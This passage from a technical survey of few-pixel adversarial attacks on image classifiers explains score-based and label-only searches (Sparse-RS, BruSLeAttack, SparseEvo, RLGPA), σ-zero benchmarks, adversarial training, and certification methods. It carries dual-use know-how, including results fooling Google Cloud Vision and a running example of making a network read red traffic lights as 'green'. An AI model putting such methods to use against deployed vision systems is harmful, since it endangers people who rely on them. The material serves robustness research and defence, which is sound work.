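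Sparse-RS did surprisingly well without the gradient. When the limit was 150 pixels, it did better than PGD₀, which uses the true gradient but forced the chosen class for only 62.8 per cent of pictures on VGG and 67.8 per cent on ResNet-50. When the limit was 150 channel values instead, PDPGD, which also uses the gradient, did better than Sparse-RS. PDPGD succeeded for 92.8 per cent of pictures on VGG and 94.2 per cent on ResNet-50, compared with 90.8 and 80.0 per cent for Sparse-RS.

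### Learning which pixels to keep

Sparse-RS forgets everything about a pixel once it has swapped it out. BruSLeAttack, from Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024), in *BruSLeAttack*, keeps a record and uses it to choose the next swap. It differs from Sparse-RS in three ways:

- It draws a random extreme colour for every pixel in advance. A changed pixel always takes its assigned colour, so the search only has to decide which pixels to change.
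- It notes how often dropping a pixel failed to lower the loss. A pixel with many such failures is probably important, so the program tends to keep it.
- When it adds pixels, it favours those whose assigned colour is far from the original one, since these should move the scores more.

Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and its assigned colour is pure red. The average difference is (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.73, so it is a better candidate than a pixel with an average difference of 0.4. As in Sparse-RS, the program keeps a swap only if the loss falls.

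Vo and colleagues tested targeted searches on 200 ImageNet pictures with five random target classes each. With about 500 pixels and 6,000 queries, BruSLeAttack forced the chosen class on ResNet-50 in more than 90 per cent of cases. Between 2,000 and 6,000 queries, its success rate was about 10 percentage points higher than that of Sparse-RS, but with about 200 pixels its lead was slight. A vision transformer was harder to fool, and the attack needed 10,000 queries to succeed as often as it had against the ResNets after 4,000. In one example, changing the predicted class from minibus to warplane took 80 pixels on ResNet-50 and 220 on the transformer.

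The method also worked on Google Cloud Vision, an online service that returns a partial list of labels with scores that are neither logits nor probabilities. The loss was the gap between the top label's score and the target's. By changing about 250 pixels with at most 5,000 queries, the method forced the chosen label on every picture shown, while Sparse-RS failed on four.

All score-based searches depend on accurate scores, which a network's owner can distort. Vo and colleagues tried BruSLeAttack on a network protected by Random Noise Defense, which adds noise to each query. With about 100 pixels and 5,000 queries, 42.6 per cent of pictures stayed correctly classified, compared with 1 per cent without the defence. This may only mean that the search has trouble telling good swaps from bad ones, so it is weak evidence that fooling the protected network takes more changed pixels. *Random Logit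 Scaling* (2026), which proposes another defence of this kind, still treats BruSLeAttack as the strongest score-based search for few-pixel changes.

### Starting from the target class

A search that receives only labels cannot measure the loss, so it cannot use the rule of keeping whatever lowers it. In the example with 50 helpful pixels, every selection with fewer than ten of them gets the same label. A search that starts from the original picture therefore does no better than the blind one, with at most one chance in 70 million of succeeding per query. It can still work where changing one or two pixels is enough, as with the traffic lights.

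Label-only searches usually start from a picture that already has a suitable label and make it more like the original. A targeted search starts from a real picture of the target class, which the network already labels as the target but which differs from the original almost everywhere. The program copies pixels from the original into it, a few at a time, and queries the network after each step. It keeps the copied pixels if the output is still the target class and otherwise undoes the step. The picture therefore keeps the target label, and its L0 distance from the original never rises. An untargeted search is easier to start because any picture with a different label from the original will do.

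In the five-pixel example from earlier, this method succeeds where adding pixels goes wrong. With all five pixels changed, the scores are 2 for A, 7.5 for B and 7 for C, so the network outputs B. Restoring pixels 1 and 2 leaves B ahead. Restoring any of the other three produces a tie or puts C ahead, so the program undoes that restoration. Whatever the order, the search ends with pixels 3, 4 and 5, which is the smallest set that works.

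In general, the search is not guaranteed to find the smallest set of pixels to change. The changed pixels can only have the colours of the starting picture, so a different starting picture may lead to a smaller set. Restoring pixels early can also prevent the search from finding a smaller set.

Restoring channel values one by one is also slow, because an ImageNet picture has 150,528 of them and a single pass would take one query for each. Pointwise, an older method, greedily tests restorations in a similar way. When Zhou and colleagues gave it 20,000 queries per picture in a targeted test on ImageNet, the median picture still differed from the original in 66 per cent of its values.

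SparseEvo, which Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe introduced in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, restores many pixels at once. It represents a candidate as a list of ones and zeros, where a one keeps the starting picture's pixel and a zero restores the original. As *SegPAR* (2026) explains, an evolutionary algorithm then improves these lists, which shrinks the search space. When Zhou and colleagues tested SparseEvo on ResNet-50 with a chosen class, the median result differed from the original in 2.75 per cent of values after 10,000 queries and 0.70 per cent after 20,000. If it changes all three channels of a pixel together, 0.70 per cent is about 350 pixels.

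RLGPA, Zhou and colleagues' own method, varies its step size. It divides the values that still differ into groups, usually of 0.2 per cent each, and tries to restore one group at a time. A group has about 300 values at first but may have only one near the end. A small neural network, trained by trial and error from one picture to the next, chooses the group size and which groups to try first. It can prioritise the smallest changes, the largest ones, or values from groups the program restored successfully before.

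Redrawing the groups during the search mattered a lot. In a targeted CIFAR-10 test, keeping them fixed raised the median number of changed values from 24.5 to 128. The learned choices mattered less, since always favouring previously successful values gave a median of 25.5, which was not significantly worse.

### What a chosen class costs

The table compares targeted results on ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Pixel counts for the label-only searches assume that all three channels change together.

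| Search | Reply it uses | Pixels allowed | Query limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | scores | 150 | 450,000 | 2.0% |
| Sparse-RS | scores | 150 | 100,000 | 95.6% |
| BruSLeAttack | scores | about 500 | 6,000 | over 90% |
| SparseEvo | label | about 250 | 20,000 | 29.0% |
| SparseEvo | label | about 500 | 20,000 | 71.5% |
| RLGPA | label | about 250 | 20,000 | 75.5% |

The rows come from three studies with different pictures and targets, so small differences between them mean little. But Vo and colleagues also directly compared an attack that uses scores with one that uses only labels. BruSLeAttack, which uses scores, did far better with 10,000 queries than the label-only SparseEvo did with 20,000.

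Zhou and colleagues report label-only searches for both goals, with limits of 2,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for a chosen class. On ResNet-50, SparseEvo changed a median of 0.26 per cent of values in untargeted attacks and 0.70 per cent for a chosen class. For RLGPA, the chosen-class figure was about nine times the untargeted one. With either method, the extra queries did not make up for the harder goal.

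Su and colleagues' one-pixel results also compare a single untargeted search with nine targeted ones, one for each wrong class. On the original CIFAR-10 pictures, at least one of the nine targeted searches succeeded for 22.7, 32.0 and 30.3 per cent of pictures on the three networks. The untargeted search succeeded for 22.6, 35.2 and 31.4 per cent. It could use up to about 40,000 queries per picture, while the nine targeted searches could use up to about 135,000 in total. A tester who only wants to know whether any error is possible gains almost nothing here by targeting each class, but the targeted searches are needed to show which wrong classes can be reached.

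## How is the average number of changed pixels measured, and what is it for current classifiers?

A search gives only an upper bound on the minimum number of pixels that must change, so a better search lowers the measured number even if the network is the same.

Cinà and colleagues ran five searches on the same ImageNet network, a ResNet-18 with no special defence, and accepted any wrong class.

| Search | Published | Median number of channel values changed |
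|---|---|---|
| EAD | 2018 | 460 |
| VFGA | 2021 | 14 |
| FMN | 2021 | 12 |
| BBadv | 2019 | 7 |
| σ-zero | 2024 | 5 |

EAD does badly partly because it was built for the L1 distance, but the medians of the other four attacks still differ by a factor of nearly three. Running time also affects the result. When σ-zero ran for 100 steps instead of 1,000, its median on this network was 10.

Even the strongest searches miss solutions that others find. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a combination of three searches that could change 20 pixels left 6.3 per cent of pictures correctly classified by one CIFAR-10 network. The paper's new search, GRS, left 4.6 per cent. Both failed on only 3.8 per cent of the pictures.

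### Failed searches, means and medians

Suppose a search may change at most 20 pixels per picture. It succeeds on eight of ten pictures, changing 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 6 pixels, and fails on the other two. The average depends on how the tester counts the failures, if at all.

| Treatment of the two failures | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| leave them out | 3.5 | 4 |
| count each as 20, the limit | 6.8 | 4 |
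| count each as infinite | infinite | 4 |
| search longer and find changes of 36 and 56 pixels | 12 | 4 |

The median stays at 4 throughout, which makes it the safer summary when some searches fail, but it doesn't reflect the two hard pictures at all. Leaving out failures is the worst choice for comparing searches, because a weak search that solves only the easy pictures gets a low average.

The median isn't useful when more than half of the searches fail. On one CIFAR-10 network, an older search called BB succeeded for only 14.7 per cent of pictures. Cinà and colleagues count a failure as an infinite distance, so they report an infinite median. If they had left the failures out, the median would have been 0, because the network misclassified about 10 per cent of the pictures without any changes, and those pictures made up most of BB's successes.

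### Pictures the network already gets wrong

Counting a misclassified picture as a distance of 0 makes an inaccurate network look fragile. The next table shows σ-zero's results on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The last five networks were trained to resist small changes spread over the whole picture, and four of them are named after the lead author of the team that made them.

| Network | Listed accuracy | Median channel values changed | Still correct after at most 24 changes |
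|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, undefended | 76.5% | 5 | 17.4% |
| Engstrom | 62.6% | 3 | 23.1% |
| Hendrycks | 76.9% | 13 | 33.3% |
| XCiT-S12 | 72.3% | 23 | 49.3% |
| Wong | 55.6% | 0 | 14.9% |
| Salman | 64.0% | 0 | 13.8% |

Judged by the median, the Engstrom network is easier to fool than the undefended one, but it also misclassifies more pictures before any pixels are changed. Among the pictures that each network first classified correctly, about 37 per cent were still classified correctly after 24 changes on the Engstrom network, compared with about 23 per cent on the undefended one. By this measure, the Engstrom network is harder to fool.

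A median of 0 means that the network misclassified at least half of the pictures before the search began. That fits poorly with the listed accuracies of 56 and 64 per cent, which were probably measured on a different sample or with a different set-up.

### Other choices that move the number

The choice of target can matter more than anything else, as the hundredfold gap in Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet tests showed.

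σ-zero changed a median of 5 channel values on both an undefended CIFAR-10 network and the undefended ImageNet network. Because ImageNet pictures are larger, that is only 0.003 per cent of an ImageNet picture, compared with 0.16 per cent of a CIFAR-10 one.

The tester also has to decide whether changes too small to see should count in full, as they do under L0. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang prefer measures of how concentrated the change is, which give tiny changes little weight (*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, 2026). These measures are useful for studying visibility, but they don't give a number of pixels.

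### Curves instead of averages

Plotting robust accuracy at every budget k avoids most of these problems. In the ten-picture example, robust accuracy is 100 per cent at k = 0, 70 per cent at k = 2, 40 per cent at k = 4 and 20 per cent from k = 6 until the attack succeeds on the first hard picture at k = 36. A failed search needs no special treatment because the picture counts as correct at every budget tried.

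Both averages can be read off the complete curve. The median is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to half or less. The mean is the area under the curve, which for whole pixels is the sum

mean distance = R(0) + R(1) + R(2) + …,

where R(k) is the robust accuracy at k as a fraction. A picture with a distance of 5 is still correct at k = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it adds five terms. Pictures misclassified from the start add nothing, which is the same as counting them as 0.

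Very different curves can have the same area. Suppose ten pictures have these distances on two networks:

- Network A: 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7
- Network B: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 26, 26

The mean is 6 pixels for both.

| Pixels allowed | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 20% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 6 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 0% | 20% |
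| 26 | 0% | 0% |

If an attacker can change up to four pixels, network A never fails and network B fails on eight pictures out of ten. If the attacker can change up to seven, B fails less often than A. Neither the mean nor a test at k = 6 alone shows this difference.

Kotyan and Vargas took an early step towards such curves by proposing to test every network at 1, 3, 5 and 10 changed pixels. They call a network "1-pixel-safe" if no one-pixel search succeeds. The name is too strong, because a better search might succeed where theirs failed. In the ten-pixel test of a network called CapsNet, one of their two search methods succeeded for 57 per cent of pictures and the other for 41 per cent.

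Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, use the area under the curve to score the searches themselves. For each picture, they take the smallest distance that any tested search found, and treat these distances as the results of one ideal search. A search then gets the score

(ρε₀ − area for this search) ÷ (ρε₀ − area for the ideal search),

where ρ is the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the ideal search leaves no picture correct. Both areas stop at ε₀.

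Suppose the network classifies four pictures correctly, and the smallest known distances are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Then ε₀ is 6 and the ideal area is 3. A search that finds distances of 2, 2 and 5 and fails on the last picture has an area of (2 + 2 + 5 + 6) ÷ 4 = 3.75. Its score is (6 − 3.75) ÷ (6 − 3) = 0.75.

σ-zero scored an average of 98.4 per cent on five CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 66.7 for PGD₀ and 39.3 for PDPGD. On four ImageNet networks, σ-zero scored 99.8 per cent. These scores compare each search with the best of only six L0 programs, all of which use gradients, so a score near 100 doesn't mean that σ-zero comes close to the true minimum.

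The benchmark also showed that a search's score can depend heavily on its implementation. One L1 search scored 91 per cent in its original version but only 26 per cent in a popular software library. The library's version restarted the search five times instead of once and used up its allowed network runs before it could try smaller changes.

### What current searches find

The usual test for a fixed number of pixels is sparse-AutoAttack. Zhong and Liu (2024) built it in *Sparse-PGD* from two versions of sparse projected gradient descent and the random search Sparse-RS. Each of these three attacks runs for up to 10,000 steps, and a picture counts as misclassified if any of them succeeds. The test counts whole pixels, and any wrong class counts as a success.

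*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* has the most recent results for this ensemble. The CIFAR-10 table below shows the percentage of pictures still correctly classified. The "Gowal" network was trained to resist small L-infinity changes, and the "Sehwag" network was trained to resist small L2 changes. A dash means the paper has no result.

| Pixels allowed | Standard network | Gowal | Sehwag |
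|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.6 | – | – |
| 5 | 5.7 | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| 8 | 0.6 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 31.3 |
| 15 | – | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| 20 | – | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 30 | – | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Each figure comes from 1,000 or 2,000 pictures, so the 20.6 per cent has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Of the two trained networks, Sehwag does better up to 15 pixels and Gowal does better from 20, although the gaps at 15 pixels and beyond are small.

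On ImageNet, the ensemble needed more pixels but a smaller share of the picture.

| Pixels allowed | Standard ResNet-50 | Salman ResNet-50 | XCiT-S12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 46.1 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 28.4 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 14.7 |

Changing fifty pixels in each photograph, or 0.1 per cent of its pixels, made the standard network misclassify all but 2.6 per cent of the photographs.

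The paper gives no average distances, but its curves give an upper bound on them. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, R(0), R(1) and R(2) are at most 1 each, R(3) and R(4) at most 0.206 each, the next three terms at most 0.057 each, and the two after that at most 0.006 each. These bounds add up to 3.6 pixels. One picture in a thousand kept its output after changes to ten pixels. Even if changing the output of such a picture took all 1,024 pixels, that would add only one pixel to the average. The average is therefore no more than about 4.6 pixels, and probably below 3.6.

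The same sum for the standard ImageNet ResNet-50 gives at most 27 pixels, plus whatever would be added by the three pictures in a thousand for which changing 100 pixels did not work. Carlini and Wagner's averages were 5.9 and 48 pixels when any wrong class counted as a success, though on different networks.

GRS did about as well as the ensemble while using less than half the computation. In 17 of 18 main comparisons, the percentage of pictures still classified correctly was at most one point higher after GRS than after the ensemble, and in 8 it was significantly lower. Over all the CIFAR-10 tests, GRS succeeded on 455 pictures that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble succeeded on 263 that GRS missed.

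### Why σ-zero wins one comparison and loses another

In Cinà and colleagues' own tests, σ-zero usually beats the members of this ensemble. On one CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 24, σ-zero succeeded for 77 per cent of pictures, compared with 73 per cent for Sparse-RS and 66 per cent for sparse projected gradient descent.

In the 2026 comparison, σ-zero was much less effective than Sparse-RS. Nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist L-infinity or L2 changes still classified 19 to 37 per cent of pictures correctly when σ-zero could change up to 20 pixels, compared with 6 to 18 per cent for Sparse-RS.

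The two comparisons use different units, since the budget of 24 counts channel values and the budget of 20 counts pixels. Suppose a picture can be misclassified by changing either 21 channel values in 21 different pixels or all 60 values in 20 pixels. σ-zero searches for changes to few channel values, so it favors the first solution, which exceeds a budget of 20 pixels. A search over whole pixels would favor the second.

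PGD₀, which also works with whole pixels, was well behind σ-zero in both the *AttackBench* ranking and σ-zero's own tests. But when the budget counted pixels instead, PGD₀ did better than σ-zero in 9 of 13 CIFAR-10 tests.

The searches in the 2026 comparison also ran longer, for 10,000 steps each. In most of the σ-zero paper's tests, the gradient searches had 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS had 2,000 queries. Cinà and colleagues repeated some tests with five times as many steps and queries, and on the network above Sparse-RS overtook σ-zero, by 83 to 81 per cent. This was unusual, as σ-zero came first on five of the eight CIFAR-10 networks tested at both lengths after the short runs and on four after the long ones.

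The unit therefore probably explains more of the disagreement than the running time does, although the networks differed too. It can't explain all of it, because σ-zero did much better on ImageNet even when the budget was set in pixels. At 50 pixels, it left fewer pictures correctly classified than Sparse-RS on four of five networks, and on one of them it did slightly better than the whole ensemble. A tester who wants the number of pixels should still use a search that minimises pixels, and run it until more steps stop helping.

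### Does training raise the number?

Adversarial training means creating altered pictures during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. Zhong and Liu created these pictures with 20 steps of their gradient search for every batch, and allowed more changed pixels than in the later test. Their sAT version trains on the altered pictures alone, while their sTRADES version balances accuracy on ordinary pictures against giving the same answer for the altered ones.

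The next table compares the trained networks with standard ones. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class version of ImageNet, and GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs, here resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered pictures, then robust accuracy against the ensemble.

| Test set | Pixels allowed | Standard network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 93.9%, 0.0% | 84.5%, 36.2% |
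| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 93.9%, 0.0% | 89.8%, 61.7% |
| ImageNet-100, sAT | 200 | 83.0%, 0.0% | 86.2%, 61.2% |
| GTSRB, sAT | 600 | 99.9%, 0.3% | 99.8%, 85.4% |

Much of this large apparent improvement depends on which search is used to measure it. The two CIFAR-10 networks, mentioned earlier, kept 75 to 84 per cent of pictures correct against the gradient search used in their training, but only 35 to 61 per cent against Sparse-RS. Researchers call this gradient masking. The training made the gradient less useful for finding which pixels to change, but changing many of those pixels still caused errors.

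Networks trained with PGD₀ are a more extreme case. One of them classified 56 per cent of pictures correctly under attack by PGD₀, but only 2.4 per cent under attack by the ensemble.

Even the ensemble's figures for the trained networks are much too high, as Zhong and Liu's own tests with square patches show. When a search could change two patches of 3 by 3 pixels anywhere in a CIFAR-10 picture, the sTRADES network classified only 46.7 per cent of pictures correctly. Two such patches cover at most 18 pixels, so every successful attack with them is also within the 20-pixel limit. If both tests used the same network, as the identical accuracy of 89.8 per cent suggests, its true robust accuracy at 20 pixels is at most 46.7 per cent, compared with the ensemble's figure of 61.7 per cent.

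The difference is even larger on ImageNet-100. The trained network classified only 10.0 per cent of pictures correctly when the attack changed two patches of 10 by 10 pixels, at most 200 pixels in total. It classified 61.2 per cent correctly when the attack searched for 200 separate pixels. Zhong and Liu take the patch results as a sign that training against scattered pixels protects poorly against other kinds of change. But the pixel search could have chosen the same pixels as the patches, so the results also show that it missed many solutions. The patch search may have found them because it has far fewer options to try.

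Training still helped. The standard CIFAR-10 network classified only 1.7 per cent of pictures correctly against the two small patches, compared with 46.7 per cent for the trained one. On ImageNet-100 the gain was small, from 4.0 to 10.0 per cent.

This kind of training is slow because each batch needs 20 search steps. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried a single step instead. Robust accuracy at 20 pixels fell from 36.2 to 0.0 per cent for sAT and from 61.7 to 31.0 per cent for sTRADES. One network trained this way correctly classified 90.4 per cent of pictures altered by a one-step search, but only 77.5 per cent of unaltered pictures. It had learned to handle the one-step search's changes, which are mostly in the wrong places. Zhong and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by training with softer labels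 and a loss function that varies more smoothly.

### Few recent figures for a chosen class

Almost all of these results come from untargeted searches, which accept any wrong class. *AttackBench* and the 2026 comparison run only untargeted searches. Zhong and Liu left targeted searches out of their ensemble because longer untargeted runs caused more errors for the same amount of computation. That makes sense when the aim is to find any error, but it leaves no standard measurement of the distance to a particular class.

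Recent targeted figures come mainly from papers that propose new searches. The ImageNet figures given earlier include 396 and 501 pixels for the least likely class (Heshmati and colleagues, 2025) and a σ-zero median of about 135 channel values for a chosen class (Zhou and colleagues, 2026). These figures can't be combined because the two studies use different units and choose their targets differently. Neither study covers traffic lights, for which a curve showing the percentage of red lights not yet classified as "green" at each number of changed pixels would be more informative than an average.

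## Can it be proved that a given number of pixels is not enough?

A search that finds no way to turn "red" into "green" with five pixels may have missed one. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) ran several search programs on the same MNIST pictures, with a time limit of ten minutes. The program from the traffic-light study changed an average of 28.0 pixels to cause an error, and their newer program changed 6.1. A tester with only the older program would have had no sign that so few pixels were enough.

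A proof has to cover every set of five pixels and every value those pixels could take. If C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k things out of n, a 28 by 28 picture has

C(784, 5) = 784 × 783 × 782 × 781 × 780 ÷ 120 ≈ 2.4 trillion

sets of five pixels. With 256 grey levels per pixel, that makes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ pictures. A computer that classified a million of them per second would need 85 billion years. Allowing a sixth pixel multiplies the number of sets by 130.

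Testing every possible change is realistic only for a single pixel. A traffic-light picture has 12,544 pixels, each with 16.8 million possible colours, so there are about 210 billion one-pixel changes, which the same computer could test in 58 hours. Testing all two-pixel changes would take it 700 million years. A proof for more than one pixel therefore has to cover many altered pictures at once.

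### Checking a grid of pictures

Wicker and colleagues proposed checking only a grid of pictures and accounting for those in between with a limit on how fast the network's confidence can change. In a grid picture, every value differs from the original by a whole number of steps of a fixed size τ. With τ = 0.5, for example, a black pixel can take the values 0, 0.5 and 1.

A Lipschitz constant, ħ, limits how fast the network's confidence in a class can change. If the picture changes by an L1 distance of s, the confidence changes by less than ħ × s. All common types of network layer have such a constant, although it may be large.

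The central theorem applies when every grid picture is a "misclassification aggregator", meaning that if the network gives the grid picture the same class as the original picture, it also gives that class to every picture within an L1 distance of τ/2 of the grid picture. Under this condition, if no grid picture within distance d of the original has the target class, then no picture within distance d has it.

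To guarantee the property, Wicker and colleagues define a minimum confidence gap, ℓ. They compare two pictures with different outputs, take the difference in the network's confidence in the first picture's class, and let ℓ be the smallest such difference over all pairs. They then require

τ ≤ 2ℓ ÷ ħ.

Moving a picture by τ/2 changes the confidence by less than ħ × τ/2. Since ħ × τ/2 is at most ℓ, the change is too small to alter the class. A tester would start with a coarse grid and refine it until a grid picture has the target class or τ is small enough for the proof.

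### Testing the theorems

The radius τ/2 is too small. Suppose there are two black pixels and τ = 0.5. The picture in which both pixels have the value 0.25 is at the centre of a grid cell, and its L1 distance to each of the four nearest grid pictures is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The radius is only 0.25, so none of the regions around the grid pictures contains this picture. In general, when m values change, the centre of a grid cell is m × τ/2 from the nearest grid pictures, so the stated radius is enough only for m = 1. A single colour pixel already has m = 3. The paper requires the regions around the grid pictures to cover the whole neighbourhood if another distance is used, but its own choice, L1, fails that condition. Dividing τ by m would fix this, as would measuring the radius in L-infinity.

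The definition of an aggregator is also a problem when the target is a chosen class, because it only separates the original class from all the others. A grid picture labelled "no light" meets the definition automatically, even if pictures labelled "green" lie right beside it. So the theorem rules out "green" only if no grid picture has a wrong label, or if some further condition keeps the class constant around each grid picture.

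The confidence gap is zero for a continuous network, because two pictures on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together, and the network's confidence in each class is then almost the same for both. The condition that the gap was meant to supply therefore becomes τ ≤ 0, which no positive τ satisfies, so the refinement never ends in a proof.

Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test pictures. This gives a positive number, but the resulting guarantee can be false. Suppose a picture has one value, x, and the network's confidence in "red" falls steadily from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.5, then rises steadily back to 1 at x = 1. Its confidence in "green" is 1 minus that, and ħ is about 2. If the data contain only x = 0 and x = 0.5, the estimate of ℓ is 1, so τ can be about 1. The grid then consists of x = 0 and x = 1. Both are "red", so the theorem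 implies that the picture is safe, although every x between 0.25 and 0.75 is "green".

These problems do not affect the distances reported for the traffic lights. Each distance came from an altered picture that the network labeled "green", and the experiments never used the theorems.

### What the follow-up repairs

Wu and colleagues, who include all three authors of the traffic-light study, use a radius that covers a whole cell. In L1 this is τ/2 times the number of values in the picture. They also replace ℓ with the margin at each grid picture, measured in probabilities. In L1, the condition is

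number of values × τ ≤ 2 × margin ÷ (largest sum of two classes' Lipschitz constants),

where one of the two classes is the grid picture's own. Every grid picture in the neighbourhood has to satisfy it.

The condition cannot hold if the neighbourhood contains both "red" and "green" grid pictures. Any path of single steps from a "red" picture to a "green" one includes two neighbouring grid pictures with different labels. These two are τ apart, and the covering radius is at least τ for a picture with at least two values, so the condition would force them to have the same label. The condition can therefore hold only if every grid picture in the neighbourhood has the same label, and then the neighbourhood contains no adversarial example.

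The paper presents the condition as a way to estimate, with a known error, the distance to the closest adversarial example. The condition doesn't work for that in L1, but it does work as a certificate. If the neighbourhood doesn't reach the class boundary, the margin stays above some positive number throughout the neighbourhood, so a fine enough grid meets the condition.

Wu and colleagues state that their results do not extend to L0. As the grid gets finer, the L1 distance between a picture and the nearest grid picture shrinks, but in L0 the two can still differ in every changed value. A certificate for few-pixel changes is still possible using L0 to choose which pictures to cover and L1 to measure the gaps between them. Rounding m changed values to the grid moves the picture by at most m × τ/2 in L1 and changes no other values.

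The main obstacle is computing time. Suppose five greyscale pixels may change, the Lipschitz constants of any two classes add up to 2, and the margin is at least 0.5 at every grid picture. Then τ can be 0.1, which gives a black pixel 11 possible values. Five black pixels therefore have 161,051 combinations of values, and there are 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels to check. At a million pictures per second, the check would take about 12,000 years.

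### Bounds from both sides

When a program can't compute the exact distance, it can still narrow the range by lowering the upper bound and raising the lower bound.

Wu and colleagues find upper bounds with the tree search from the traffic-light study. For lower bounds they use A*, a search method that works outwards from the original. For each picture, it adds the distance covered so far to the least distance that could remain, which is the margin divided by the sum of the Lipschitz constants. It then continues from the picture with the smallest total. When it has explored all grid pictures up to some distance without finding the target class, that distance becomes the new lower bound.

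For one MNIST "4", the upper bound was 2.84 and the lower bound 0.012, both in L2. A pixel can change by as much as 1, so the lower bound doesn't prove that changing one pixel is not enough. For a single pixel, it rules out only changes of up to three steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Each round of the A* search took minutes at first and later up to hours. When the researchers let the programs change more pixels in the same number of rounds, the gap between the two bounds was wider.

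*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* works directly with L0 and averages the bounds over many pictures. For every set of t pixels, the program tries four values per pixel and records the largest fall in the network's confidence in the current class. If the network gives a new label to the picture with the largest fall overall, t pixels are enough. Otherwise, the program counts t pixels as not enough and moves on to t + 1. For the upper bound, it combines the most damaging changes until the label changes, then removes the unnecessary ones.

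On a network for MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, the program ran up to t = 3 on 5,300 pictures. The midpoint between the average lower and upper bounds was 1.97 pixels after t = 1, and the final estimate was 2.1. The t = 1 stage took less than a tenth of a second per picture. On full-size digits, the researchers tested 2,400 pictures and stopped at t = 2. The next stage would have needed 80 million sets with 64 combinations each, or about 5 billion classifications per picture.

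The lower bounds are less secure than the paper presents them. The proof assumes that if any change of t pixels alters the label, then the one with the largest fall in confidence does too. That is true for two classes but not for three:

| | "red" | "green" | "no light" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | "red" |
| Change pixel 1 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | "red" |
| Change pixel 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | "green" |

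Pixel 1 causes the larger fall, so the program would check only that picture and conclude that one pixel is not enough. The program has already computed the outputs for all the other grid pictures, so it could check their labels with little extra computation. That would still leave the values between the four grid levels unchecked. The researchers use a Lipschitz constant to cover those values, but the bound is only as reliable as the constant, and they don't report checking that the margins were large enough. These gaps don't affect the upper bounds.

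The paper also claims to prove that computing the distance is NP-hard. Its proof only counts the steps of a grid search, which shows that this method is slow but does not rule out a faster one.

### Covering many sets at once

Newer programs calculate a lower bound on the margin over a whole region of pictures instead of using grids. If the bound is above zero, every picture in the region keeps its class. In the simplest region, a chosen set of pixels can take any values and the rest are fixed.

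If a program can prove that 50 particular pixels may vary freely without changing the class, it has also settled every set of five pixels among those 50, of which there are 2.1 million. The task is then to choose larger sets so that every set of five lies inside at least one of them. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. A small example has seven pixels and allows two to change. There are 21 pairs, but these seven triples contain all of them:

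{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}.

For five pixels of an MNIST digit, checking pixels in sets of 50 reduces the minimum number of checks from 2.4 trillion to about 1.15 million. A real design needs more because the sets overlap.

Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen presented a program based on this idea, Calzone, at the conference SPLASH (2023). Larger sets cover more cases, but their proofs are more likely to fail, because a proof for a set of 50 pixels must allow all 50 to change when only five can. When a proof fails, Calzone covers that set with smaller ones and tries again. It picks the sizes in advance, using samples to estimate how often proofs for sets of each size succeed and how long they take. If the proof for a set of just five pixels still fails, Calzone uses an exact solver, which represents the network as equations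 with on-off variables and either finds an altered picture with a new label or proves that none exists.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) reports that Calzone often reached its five-hour time limit at five pixels. The paper's program, CoVerD, allows sets of different sizes within one design and predicts which design will be quickest. Within 42 minutes, it proved some digits safe against six-pixel changes.

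### Using the limit on changed pixels

Calzone and CoVerD let all the pixels in a set change together, far more than a few-pixel search may change. A tighter calculation uses the limit on how many pixels may change. Suppose a program has found a linear function that never exceeds the margin and equals 2 at the original picture. If the largest drops that single pixels can cause in the function are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, three pixels can lower it by at most 1.9. The margin therefore stays above zero, and three pixels are not enough. Four pixels can lower the function to −0.2, but this doesn't prove that four are enough, because the true margin may be higher.

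Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, worked out the smallest convex region that contains every picture reachable by changing a few pixels. Methods that use linear functions work with convex regions, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. The set of reachable pictures is not convex. If a picture consists of two black pixels and only one may change, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are allowed, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), has two changed pixels. In this example, the smallest convex region is a triangle with half the area of the square in which both pixels vary freely.

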